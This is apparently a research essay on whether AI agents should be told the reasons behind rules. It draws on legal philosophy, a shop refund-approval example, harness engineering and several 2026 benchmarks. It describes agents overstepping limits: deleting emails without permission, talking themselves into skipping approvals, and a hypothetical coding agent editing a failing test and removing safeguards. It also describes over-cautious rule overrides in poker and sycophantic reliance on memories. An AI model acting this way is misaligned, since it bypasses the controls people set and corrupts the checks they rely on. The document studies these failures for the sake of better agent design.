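In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999), the philosopher Joseph Raz analyses a rule as a reason to do what it requires, combined with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain competing reasons. Suppose a customer with a $300 claim is polite, in a hurry, and has used the shop for ten years. These are reasons to pay immediately. On Raz's account, the approval rule removes them from the decision rather than outweighing them. The exclusion has limits, so evidence that someone had stolen the customer's account could still count.

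The managers weighed fraud losses against delays when they made the rule, so an agent that follows it doesn't have to repeat their work for each customer, with less information than they had. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, illustrates Raz's condition for obeying an authority with a soldier, who should follow a general's orders if doing so makes the soldier more likely to do what the reasons support. The shop's managers have seen the list of fraud cases and the agent sees only one claim, so the condition probably holds here, at least until the provider changes its terms.

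This doesn't yet show that the shop should keep its reasons from the agent. Hatzistavrou separates three things an exclusionary reason might forbid: acting on the competing reasons, thinking about them, and reopening the question they bear on. Raz accepts only the ban on acting. Hatzistavrou would add the ban on reopening the question, but not the ban on thinking. Someone who has rightly decided to spend a holiday on Santorini can still daydream about beaches elsewhere. Similarly, an agent could read the minutes of the managers' meeting and still follow the rule as Raz intends. To justify withholding the minutes, a sceptic must also claim that language models are bad at reading a reason without acting on it.

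Other philosophers doubt Raz's account. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (Himma, 2024) argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. Raz also holds that rules are opaque, because someone who reads a rule learns what to do but not what is good about doing it. In *The Opaqueness of Rules*, Hass replies that the reader does learn a little, since whoever made the rule chose it over other options and must have thought it worthwhile. Hass concludes that legal rules can give people reasons only by restating reasons they already have. If the refund rule likewise abbreviates existing reasons, an agent will need those reasons in full whenever the rule fits a case badly.

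### Why follow a rule that fits badly?

Schauer's theory in *Playing by the Rules*, which he summarises in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), starts from the fact that rules generalise. A restaurant's ban on dogs is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it lets in bears and pigs. The refund rule is over-inclusive when an honest customer has to wait for a manager to approve a $300 refund, and under-inclusive when the agent pays a fraudulent claim for $190. DeCew notes in a review of the book that Schauer doesn't regard such rules as defective.

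In Schauer's terms, a rule is entrenched when people treat it as a reason for a decision even where it serves its purpose badly. Someone who drops the rule in those cases is using it only as a rule of thumb. Entrenchment can produce absurd results. A badly drafted American law required people to file papers "before December 31", and the Supreme Court held plaintiffs who filed on December 31 to that wording.

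Schauer defends entrenchment by arguing that people who are free to depart from a rule also make mistakes. They misjudge what is fair or sensible, which may do more harm than following the rule in cases it fits badly. The two kinds of error can be compared by multiplying how often each happens by the harm it does.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 claims above $200 at the shop are fraudulent and that managers catch every one they review. Each honest customer who waits for approval costs the shop $2 in goodwill, and each missed fraud costs $300. If the agent follows the rule as written, 980 honest customers wait, which costs $1,960. Now suppose the agent may skip approval for claims it considers honest, and it still sends 100 honest customers to a manager, which costs $200. Discretion is then cheaper than the rule if the agent misses five frauds, for a total of $1,700,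 but more expensive if it misses six, for a total of $2,000.

So the argument depends on how good the decision-maker is, and Schauer says the comparison won't always favour the rule. A better model might be worth trusting with exceptions that its predecessor would have handled badly. But the share of frauds that an agent misses may rise over time, because customers who discover that it will waive approval for a good enough story have an incentive to tell one.

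Schauer also separates applying a rule from revising it. He imagines a police officer who concludes, perhaps correctly, that recording a suspect without a court order would prevent serious crimes and have none of the usual dangers. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer add an exception to the law, because the question is who should have the power to change it. By this argument, the shop's agent should keep asking for approval after the provider makes refunds reversible, and the managers should decide whether to drop the rule, as the last entry in the full record requires. This limits what an agent may do with the reasons for a rule, but it doesn't justify hiding those reasons from the agent.

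### What reasons cost

The first practical objection to giving agents reasons is that they add too much text. The refund rule is seven words long, and its full record is nearly 200. A policy with 100 such rules would grow from about 700 words to almost 20,000, and most of the added text would be irrelevant to any given request. Even if it all fits in the context window, the agent has to find the few sentences that matter.

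A more serious worry is that an agent that knows the purpose of a rule can argue itself into an exception. It might reason that the approval step exists to stop fraud, but this customer has ordered for ten years and sent a photograph of the damage, so the claim is honest and approval would serve no purpose. Each step sounds sensible, but the agent can't tell whether the photograph is real. The airline agent made a similar mistake when it paid compensation to a customer who falsely claimed Gold status. Schauer expects that people who reconsider their own role will usually decide they should have more power, and he thinks this may justify training them to give rules some weight in every case.

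The worry is plausible, but withholding the reasons may not remove it. A model has read about refund fraud in training and can easily guess why a shop would want a manager to approve large refunds. If it guesses only "fraud", it will miss the other reason, that the shop can't get its money back, which is the better argument for caution.

An agent that uses the rule's purpose to request approval for two suspicious $150 refunds causes a delay, while one that uses it to skip approval may lose the shop $300 for good. The shop could therefore let its agent depart from the rule's wording only to ask for more approvals.

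### Turning the refund rule into a check

Text can influence an agent's choice, but it can't make an action impossible. In the preprint *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leaves the agent able to act, from an effective gate, which blocks the action. Jarmak describes an incident in which a database and the data needed to restore it were both exposed to the same failure. Jarmak also points out that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities.

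Developers have several ways to build such barriers. A test runs a program and compares the result with the correct one. A type check rejects code that passes the wrong kind of data, so a payment function could accept only an "approved refund" that the managers' software had created. A permission gate stops an action until someone authorises it. The shop could put a gate inside the refund tool:

1. The agent requests a payment and gives the claim number and the amount.
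2. The tool adds the amount to everything the shop has already refunded on that claim.
3. If the total is $200 or less, the tool pays.
4. If the total is higher, the tool looks for a manager's approval that covers it. Without one, it refuses to pay and returns a message telling the agent to request approval.

The first $150 goes through. The second would bring the total to $300, so the tool refuses it, even if the agent has never seen the policy. This works only if the approval has to come from a manager's account that the agent can't use and the agent has no other way to pay. The tool also has to process one request at a time for each claim, because otherwise it could check two simultaneous $150 requests each against a previous total of zero.

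| Situation | What the tool does | What the managers would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Two $150 refunds on one claim | Refuses the second | Approval before the second |
| Two claims of $150 for the same order | Pays both | A manager to look at them |
| $300 in store credit, issued with another tool | Nothing | A new decision about credit |
| A $300 refund after the provider makes refunds reversible | Refuses without approval | A review of the rule |

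The check solves the problem it was built for but misses the same cases as the improved rule. The managers could make the tool add up refunds by order or by customer, and apply the same limit to credit, but only after someone has thought of these cases. Adding to the check would not help with the case in the last row, where the tool would go on enforcing a rule whose main justification had disappeared.

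### How builders put this into practice

The software that runs a model's tools and controls its context is often called a harness. In February 2026, OpenAI's engineers described how they designed one in a post titled *Harness Engineering*, the same title as the source-code study of eleven agents. Over five months, a team that began with three engineers had Codex write all the code for a software product, which grew to about a million lines.

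The team first tried putting all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md file. The file took up room that the agent needed for the task and the code. With so many instructions marked as important, the agent tended to copy nearby patterns instead of finding the right guidance. The file also filled up with outdated rules, and its format made it hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of more detailed documents.

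The team maintains those documents much as it maintains code. Automatic checks confirm that the documents are up to date, correctly structured and linked to one another. A "doc-gardening" agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

Rules about the code itself often become checks. The engineers write, "When documentation falls short, we promote the rule into code". The program has a fixed set of layers, from data types to the user interface, and each layer may depend on others in only one direction. Custom linters, which are programs that scan code for violations, enforce this along with naming rules and limits on file size. Their error messages explain how to fix the problem, so the agent gets the guidance when it breaks the rule. Supporters of the delivery view would also approve of this.

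*Harness Engineering*, a study of eight agents' source code across one quarter of 2026, reports a similar shift, with developers moving rules about behaviour from prompts into configuration. It also cites an experiment in which software automatically redesigned a coding agent. The improvement came from changes to tools, memory and the software between the model and its tools, while changes to the standing instructions alone did not account for it. But standing instructions aren't the same as reasons, and the memory may well have contained some reasons.

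OpenAI's account is weaker evidence for the fifth view than its checks alone suggest. The folder that accompanies the short file contains design documents, a statement of core beliefs, and plans with decision logs. The engineers warn that an agent can't see a Slack discussion that settled a design question unless someone records it in the project. They removed reasons from the text that every session loads, but kept them where an agent could look them up. They also had no comparison team, and they say they don't yet know whether the code will stay coherent over several years.

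### Who needs to know why a check exists?

The main reply to the fifth view is that a check covers only what its author foresaw. Schauer likewise argues that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fit badly in a situation nobody could have imagined when writing it. Many instructions are also hard to check automatically. Software can add up refunds, but it can't easily tell whether an apology was sincere or whether a product description would mislead a customer. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website about OpenAI's post of the same name, argues that harnesses can only partly make developers' experience explicit, and should direct people's attention to where it matters most.

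Checks also need maintenance. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to make refunds faster. The agent finds that the tool is slow because it handles requests one at a time and adds up old payments before each new one. Nothing in the code explains either step. If the agent removes them and changes the test that fails as a result, split refunds will work again. The risk is greater when agents write the checks themselves, as Codex did for OpenAI's linters, because no person may ever have known the details.

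A supporter of the fifth view can accept this and store the reasons beside the check, where anyone who changes the check will see them. The agent that serves customers would still see only the rule and the tool's error messages. This arrangement follows Schauer's distinction between applying a rule and revising it. It is probably the most defensible version of the view, but it works less well when one agent does both jobs, as coding agents often do, or when the agent that serves customers is the first to meet a case the rule doesn't cover.

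### What should happen if the reasons are added?

If the fifth view is right, adding reasons to a clear rule will change an agent's results very little. With ordinary claims, the shop's agent should request approval about as often whether it has the seven-word rule or the full record. When customers plead for exceptions, the agent with the full record might do slightly worse. Putting the check in the payment tool should help more than any change to the text, because the check works even when the agent ignores what it has read.

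The training studies described earlier don't settle this, because they didn't compare agents reading the same rule with and without its reasons. A later section covers experiments on that question. The prediction would be wrong if agents with the full record noticed cases like the two claims on one order more often than agents without it, and didn't grant more unjustified exceptions.

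## Do agents go wrong before or after they read the text?

If search is the main problem, an agent should do well once it has the right text. Researchers can test this by putting the relevant passages into the model's input and counting the errors that remain. In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted emails without permission even when the instruction was in its input.

### A bank's policies with the search removed

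Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on much harder tasks in *τ-Knowledge*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference. They created a fictional bank with 698 documents about its products, procedures and software tools, and wrote 97 customer-service tasks. The average task requires about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but given the card's history, the bank's policy requires the agent to cancel it. An agent completes a task only if the bank's records end up exactly right.

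In one condition, agents searched the documents with command-line tools. In another, the researchers put exactly the documents a task required into the model's input. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each task could be completed from those documents alone. The table shows how often agents completed a task in a single attempt.

| Model | Agent searches | Documents supplied |
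|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.6% | 15.7% |
| Average | 20.1% | 31.9% |

On average, agents that searched failed about 80 of every 100 attempts, and supplying the documents removed about 12 of those failures, or about 15%. Meta's reminders removed a similar share of Sonnet's failures on τ²-bench.

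Selecting the right documents matters, as the delivery view holds. When Shi and colleagues put the entire collection of about 195,000 tokens into the input, the best models completed about 12% of tasks, fewer than when the models searched the collection. But agents still failed two attempts in three when given exactly the documents they needed.

Agents can score this low even if they understood most of what they read. An agent that got each required tool call right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 37% of tasks that need nine or ten calls (0.9^9.5).

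### Newer models and their remaining errors

τ²-bench tests policy-following with little or no search, because agents get the policy and most of the procedures at the start. Recent models do well on it. Sierra, the company that develops these benchmarks, reports that frontier models routinely complete more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecoms tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom*, a set of independent test runs, the top two models reach 99.1%, so the telecoms tasks can hardly separate the best models any more. Airline tasks are harder. *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page hosted by Princeton University, gives that model 79.5% on a cleaned version of the original airline tasks.

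Scores depend heavily on the set-up. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists an unverified score of 91.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, while the Meta researchers measured 66.2% for the same model across all three businesses. Even so, the best current models can evidently follow a fairly complicated policy when given its text.

The banking tasks are in the successor benchmark, τ³-bench, which Sierra released in March 2026. By May, according to ZenML, a software company that summarised Sierra's figures, GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of these tasks on the first try and 20.6% in all four attempts. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

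These scores are higher than the 39.7% that Claude Opus 4.5 achieved with the documents supplied. If the set-ups are comparable, better search can't explain the whole improvement, because the earlier models scored no more than 40% even when they didn't have to search. The newer models must also be making better use of what they read, though they still fail about half the tasks.

Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failed attempts in their experiments, then grouped the explanations. The four groups they describe cover a little under half of the failures and include attempts in which agents had to search.

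- In about 23%, agents searched inefficiently or made assumptions. Asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many assumed that the customer meant credit cards.
- In about 14.5%, they misjudged how products interact. Many recommended a savings account with a promotional bonus when another account paid more without one.
- In about 5%, they did things in the wrong order. The bank rejects any increase in a credit limit while a dispute is pending, but agents opened the dispute first because the customer had mentioned it first.
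- In about 4%, they believed the customer. The bank's system said a dispute was under review, the customer said it had been approved, and many agents paid.

Only the searches in the first group are clearly a problem of getting text to the agent. In the cases of wrong order and misplaced trust, an agent could have every relevant sentence in its input and still go wrong, because those sentences don't include an explanation of how they apply to this customer's requests.

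### Memories that should not decide the answer

An agent can also fail by following a text it should have set aside. *MemSyco-Bench*, a July preprint by Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), studies this using stored memories of what users had said. It focuses on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy.

In a preliminary experiment, researchers asked factual questions with and without a memory that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, before asking whether the Great Wall is visible from space, they added the user's recollection of learning at school that it is. Such memories reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised its rate of sycophantic answers from 24.3% to 52.3%. The researchers put the memory directly before the question, so no search was involved.

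The main benchmark tests whether an agent properly uses memories hidden in long conversations. The table shows the accuracy of two models with A-Mem, one of the seven memory systems in the study.

| Situation | What the agent should do | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | Disregard the user's past beliefs and tastes | 36% | 61% |
| Preference from another setting | Keep it to that setting | 53% | 83% |
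| Preference against evidence | Follow the evidence | 26% | 83% |
| Preference that has changed | Follow the current one | 24% | 73% |
| Request for personal advice | Use the preference | 55% | 58% |

Errors after retrieval are clearest when a user's preference conflicts with the evidence. For example, a user might have a favourite laptop and ask which of two laptops has the better specifications. In such conflicts, A-Mem always retrieved both the preference and the evidence for Qwen3-8B, but the model answered correctly only 26% of the time. Across all five situations and three memory systems, 61–62% of Qwen3-8B's errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

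That percentage depends on the benchmark, which Xiang and colleagues designed to include misleading memories. They found the opposite pattern in four older memory benchmarks, where agents answered wrongly without the evidence on 47.4–66.1% of questions and with it on only 5.8–13.7%. Most questions in those benchmarks require an agent to recall something and use it directly. So the delivery view explains most errors when a stored text contains the answer, and far fewer when the agent has to judge whether to rely on the text.

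The memory system matters too. In the conflict cases, almost all of the errors with LightMem and SuperMemory occurred because the system failed to retrieve the evidence. A stronger model can't fix this, because it never receives the evidence either. With A-Mem, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much better than Qwen3-8B, but it scored only 4% in these cases with LightMem.

The researchers told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate. This instruction raised accuracy on conflicts by 31.6 points when the model had the full conversation in its input. But it lowered accuracy on personal advice by 13 to 21 points, both with the full conversation and with each of three memory systems, because the model ignored preferences it should have used. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy in every set-up. A general warning evidently made the model more cautious without making it better at telling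 which memories applied.

### True facts with conditions attached

Suppose two lab notebooks both report p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong 3% of the time. One researcher chose the outcome and the sample size in advance, while the other checked 20 outcomes and stopped when one looked significant. With the usual threshold of 0.05 and 20 independent outcomes, chance alone would produce at least one significant result 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so only the first researcher's result can confirm a hypothesis.

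*The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (Pan and Chen, 2026), an October preprint, presents SciValidityBench, a benchmark built around such cases. It has 64 types of task from six fields, including clinical research and machine learning. In each task, a model reads the history of an experiment and chooses an action. The history contains everything the model needs, but the conditions that govern a result are in different entries from the result. For instance, one entry records when the researcher fixed the analysis plan, and another when someone first looked at the data.

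The researchers compared several ways of presenting the history. One gave the model every entry, and another gave it up to five entries found by a keyword search. A third included what a program had concluded from the entries taken together, for example that someone had seen the data before the plan was fixed. The table shows how often each model chose a valid action.

| Model | Every entry | Keyword search | Conditions worked out |
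|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8% | 80.2% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.3% | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6% | 58.6% | 69.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 48.0% | 47.5% | 60.9% |

Search made little difference. The models improved when the program connected the entries for them, which suggests that they had been failing at that step. This also favours the third view, since Doyle's truth maintenance system makes a similar connection when it labels the refund rule "out" after the provider's announcement. The shop's agent could have both the rule's record and the provider's new terms in its input without noticing that the new terms undermine the rule.

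The program's output may have come close to revealing the answer. In 22 of the task types, it overlapped exactly with the correct action. Without those types, the models still gained 8.3 to 14.8 points over a version that connected the entries only by sequence and shared objects. A stricter comparison, on a smaller set of tasks, used a text of the same length with the same facts but omitted the worked-out conditions. Including them raised Qwen's and Mistral's scores by about 19 points, made almost no difference to Gemma's, and lowered Phi's by 29.5 points.

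Pan and Chen also changed a single decisive fact and checked whether the model's answer changed, or stayed the same, as it should. With the conditions worked out, Qwen passed this test on every pair and Phi on only 44%. All four models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The main comparison did not include frontier models, but the difference between Qwen and Phi is a reason to expect better results from them.

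### Verdicts that survive without the rule

An agent may also reach the right decision without using the rule. The shop could check by deleting the refund rule from the agent's input and seeing whether the agent still requests approval for a $300 refund. If it does, its earlier correct decisions were not evidence that it was following the rule.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, another October preprint, ran this kind of test on regulations and platform policies from 20 areas, such as data protection and finance. They gave five models a case and the rule that governed it, and asked whether the case complied. Then they deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or reversed its obligations by turning "must" into "must not". For a case d, a rule R and an altered rule R′, they counted how often

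V(d, R) ≠ V(d, R′)

where V is the model's verdict.

| Model | Rule deleted | Rule from another area | Obligations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Llama Guard, a safety filter the researchers adapted to this task, labeled almost every case compliant and was right only 51% of the time. The other four models were right in 90–92% of cases with the rule and stayed within four points of that without it. Most of the cases must therefore have been answerable without the rule. A model doesn't need the text of a privacy law to guess that a company shouldn't sell its customers' medical records in secret. This is a weakness of the test cases as much as of the models, since such cases can't distinguish a model that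 uses the rule from one that ignores it.

For each of the four general models, Sadhu and colleagues selected the cases where deleting the rule had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. There were between 94 and 187 of these per model, out of almost 4,000. When they substituted a rule from another area in these cases, at least 73% of the verdicts changed. They conclude that models respond to the rule when it decides the outcome. But the verdict in these cases had already changed once, so some may have been selected only because the model's verdict was unstable. Only one of the four models changed its verdicts clearly more often than the researchers expected by chance.

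Asking models to quote the most relevant clause before giving a verdict did not significantly improve any of them, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.8 points. The researchers tested this on cases where Llama 3.3 70B had never changed its verdict. There was little room for improvement, though, because the two Llama models that the researchers examined further were already right in about 92% of these cases.

The comparison is also flawed because it changed two things at once. The prompt that asked for a quotation also included the whole rule, whereas the ordinary prompt cut off each rule after 300 characters. In the main experiment, this cut may have kept some decisive clauses from reaching the model, and the resulting failures would be delivery failures after all.

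The results also vary with the material. In a test where models check claims against contract excerpts, the claim took the place of the rule, and altering it changed 31.8% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts, about four times the rate on the regulations.

### A rule that the model repeats and then overrides

In poker, a program can check every decision against a rule. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), a preprint from June, compared language models' moves in Texas Hold'em with a rule based on two numbers. Equity is a player's estimated share of the pot, given the cards. Pot odds are the cost of staying in, divided by the pot including that payment. A player who must pay 20 chips to stay in a pot of 100 has pot odds of 20/120, or about 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (pay to stay in).

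The table shows how often the models' moves matched the rule under three kinds of prompt.

| Model | No guidance | Told to reason step by step | Given a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.1% | 61.0% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.9% | 56.9% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 54.7% | 54.4% | 59.9% |

Giving the models a rule did not reliably help, but the rule in the prompt was looser than the one used for scoring. The prompt's rule was to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, so a model that called with a strong hand followed the rule and still lost a point. The prompt also required an answer without written reasoning. For both reasons, the table is poor evidence that models ignore rules.

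In a follow-up experiment, Wang gave Haiku the exact scoring rule and had it write down its estimate of equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Of the 653 errors that could be classified, 38% came from bad estimates and 29% were close decisions. In the other 33%, the decision contradicted the model's own numbers and the rule it had just written down. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule required a raise. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". All but one of the 218 errors of this kind were too cautious.

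Haiku had the rule and could repeat it, so the errors did not come from search or memory. It also carried out the decisions it announced more than 99% of the time. It went wrong by reopening a question that the rule had settled, which is what supporters of the fifth view fear from an agent that weighs reasons. When the prompt told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, this kind of error fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

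Haiku may have been right to hesitate, however. The rule is crude, and a good player might also hesitate to raise with a middling hand against several opponents. The tendency also varies between models. Only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors contradicted its own numbers and rule, and about half came from bad estimates.

### How to separate search, rules and reasons

Agents can go wrong after they read the right text, and frontier models still did on the bank's tasks in early 2026. But an agent can fail to apply a rule even when it understands the reason for it. An agent that pays a customer before a dispute is settled might be able to explain why banks wait. It may have lost track of the dispute during a long conversation, or given too much weight to the customer's latest message. None of these experiments compared a model that knew why a rule existed with the same model when it knew only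 the rule.

Researchers could separate the possible causes with a single set of tasks by independently varying three things: whether the agent has to search for the text or is given it, whether the text contains the rule, and whether it contains the reasons. This gives eight conditions. For the shop, the most useful comparisons would be these.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
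| Agent searches for the rule, or receives it | How much search costs |
| Agent receives the rule, or no text | Whether its decisions depend on the rule |
| Agent receives the rule, or the rule with its reasons | Whether reasons add anything |
| Agent receives the reasons, or the rule with its reasons | Whether it still needs the rule |

Suppose an agent handles 50% of claims correctly when it has to search for the rule, 65% when it is given the rule, and 80% when it is also given the reasons. Fixing the search and adding the reasons would then each improve accuracy by 15 percentage points, and the remaining 20% of claims would still go wrong for some other cause. If the agent instead scored 95% with the rule alone, the shop could spend its money on search and not give the agent the minutes.

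The claims would have to include some that the rule clearly covers, some that it misses, such as two claims on one order, and some in which a customer pleads for an exception. The approval limit should vary between versions of the test, so that an agent can't succeed by guessing what a typical shop would want. The full record is much longer than the rule, so another group of agents should receive the rule padded with irrelevant text to the same length.

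Researchers could test whether a failure comes from not understanding the reason for a rule by asking the same model, in a separate session, what the rule is for and whether two $150 refunds would defeat that purpose. If the model answers correctly but still makes both payments while handling refunds, it has understood the reason and failed to use it. The shop would then do better to have the payment tool add up the refunds than to write a longer explanation.

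## Do agents work better when they are given the reasons?

Several research groups have measured what changes when agents get more background on their work, but none compared the same record with and without its reasons. Most of these experiments either mixed the reasons in with other information or left them out, so the results are mainly about the value of background in general.

### Taking over half-finished work

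When one agent takes over from another partway through a task, it can read the changed files, but they don't show what the first agent tested or why it made each change. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026), a preprint from June, measured how much work it takes to figure this out again. The study used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a real problem in a Python project and hidden tests check the result.

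An agent running the open model Qwen3.6-27B began each task. The researchers saved the state of the project at up to three points: after the agent's first edit to the program, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. Only 31 tasks reached the third point, which gave 181 saved states in all. From each of these, a second agent tried to finish the task under four conditions. It received one of the following:

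- only the project's files and the original task;
- the same, plus the first agent's full log of commands, results and messages;
- the same files and task, plus a summary of the log in ordinary prose;
- the same files and task, plus structured notes with fixed fields, such as the changed files, the latest test result, remaining uncertainty and a recommended next step.

The table shows the results for three models acting as the second agent. An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

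| Second agent | Measure | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Tasks solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Tasks solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral Small 2 | Tasks solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
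| Devstral Small 2 | Median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |

When agents had the history, the median number of events fell by 20–59%, and the amount of text they read over a whole task fell by 42–63%. The full log made the first prompt about 12 times as long, but the agents explored much less afterward. These figures leave out the work of writing the notes, and some of the reductions may be small. When KC and Budathoki compared matched runs, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in Gemma's events with structured notes was 1% to 18%.

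Success rates rose less. The full log produced a statistically significant gain for every model, but the summary and the structured notes did so only for Devstral, which had the lowest success rate without history.

Much of Devstral's gain came from the 61 of 181 saved states in which the first agent's code already passed the hidden tests, so the second agent only had to leave the solution intact. With the files alone, Devstral failed to do so in 14 of these cases. The next table shows how many more tasks it solved with each kind of history than with the files alone.

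| State of the work at takeover | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished (110 cases) | +12 | +3 | +8 |
| Already solved (61 cases) | +11 | +13 | +10 |
| Existing features broken (10 cases) | +4 | +1 | +1 |

With summaries, 13 of the 17 additional successes were solutions that Devstral would otherwise have spoiled. An agent needs to know that work is finished to leave it alone, but it can know this about its progress without knowing the reason for any decision.

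The structured notes had no field for the reasons behind an edit or for approaches the first agent had rejected. The log and the summary may have included some reasons, but they also included test results, error messages and file names. The full log gave the highest success rates, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of any reasons it contained. In the cases that KC and Budathoki describe, evidence seems to have mattered most. In one case, structured notes identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the first agent's partial fix, and they succeeded where every other condition failed. In another, the notes did not make clear whether the code had passed its tests, and they failed.

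The researchers also saw agents trust the first agent's interpretation too much and continue with an approach that wasn't working. Recording a wrong reason could cause the same problem by making a bad approach look well thought out.

### Context files that agents follow without solving more

A context file such as AGENTS.md describes a whole project and is used for every task, whereas handoff notes describe a single task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help, using 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had added context files. Each agent attempted the tasks with no context file, with a file generated by a language model, and with the developers' own file.

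| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by about 2. Neither change was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files made almost no difference on 300 tasks from better-known projects. The generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20–23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

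A failure to follow instructions can't explain the results, because the agents ran more tests, searched more and read more of the code when the researchers added a context file to the same project. They also used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Part of that difference may come from the projects, since a file is more likely to mention uv if the project already uses it.

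One likely explanation is that the files repeated what agents could find elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the projects, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average. Most generated files contained an overview of the project's structure, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

The choice of measure also matters, because the tests check whether a program works, and an agent usually gets no credit for following a project's conventions. The shop would make a similar mistake if it judged its agent only by whether customers received their refunds, since an agent that skipped every approval could get a perfect score. The researchers recommend context files for unusual conventions and requirements of this kind.

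The researchers did not record how many of the files gave reasons. They tested GPT-5.2 again after removing three common types of content from the generated files, one at a time. They removed the overview, the advice on tools and the instructions for testing. None of the removals changed the success rate significantly, though dropping the testing instructions made the agent cheaper to run. All three types of content are descriptions of where things are or instructions on what to do, so the experiment gives little information about the effect of giving reasons.

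### Failures that a context file did not fix

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a preprint from July, looked more closely at why the files fail to help. It reports 288 runs on tasks from three Python projects, 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. The agents worked with no context file, with the project's file in every prompt, or with reference pages they could choose to open. Under these conditions, in that order, Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%.

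The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that a test of this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. The examination of runs that failed only a few tests is more informative. In one, the agent built the required compiler optimisation but made an error in it. In another, the program had to renew its login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in carrying out the work, not knowledge that a context file could supply.

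Another reading of the token case is that a record of why the developers wanted early renewal might have led the agent to the right design. The project's existing context file evidently didn't do so. When Khatri reran the task, Claude Code passed two of three attempts without the file and one of three with it. But the file was general and hadn't been written for this task. Khatri leaves open whether a document stating a specific fact the agent couldn't infer would do better.

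The context file for opshin, the compiler project, did include something close to a reason, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. That is a reason to run only the relevant tests, and Claude Code apparently acted on it. It ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with the reference pages. The average attempt took about 34 minutes with either form of context, down from 45.

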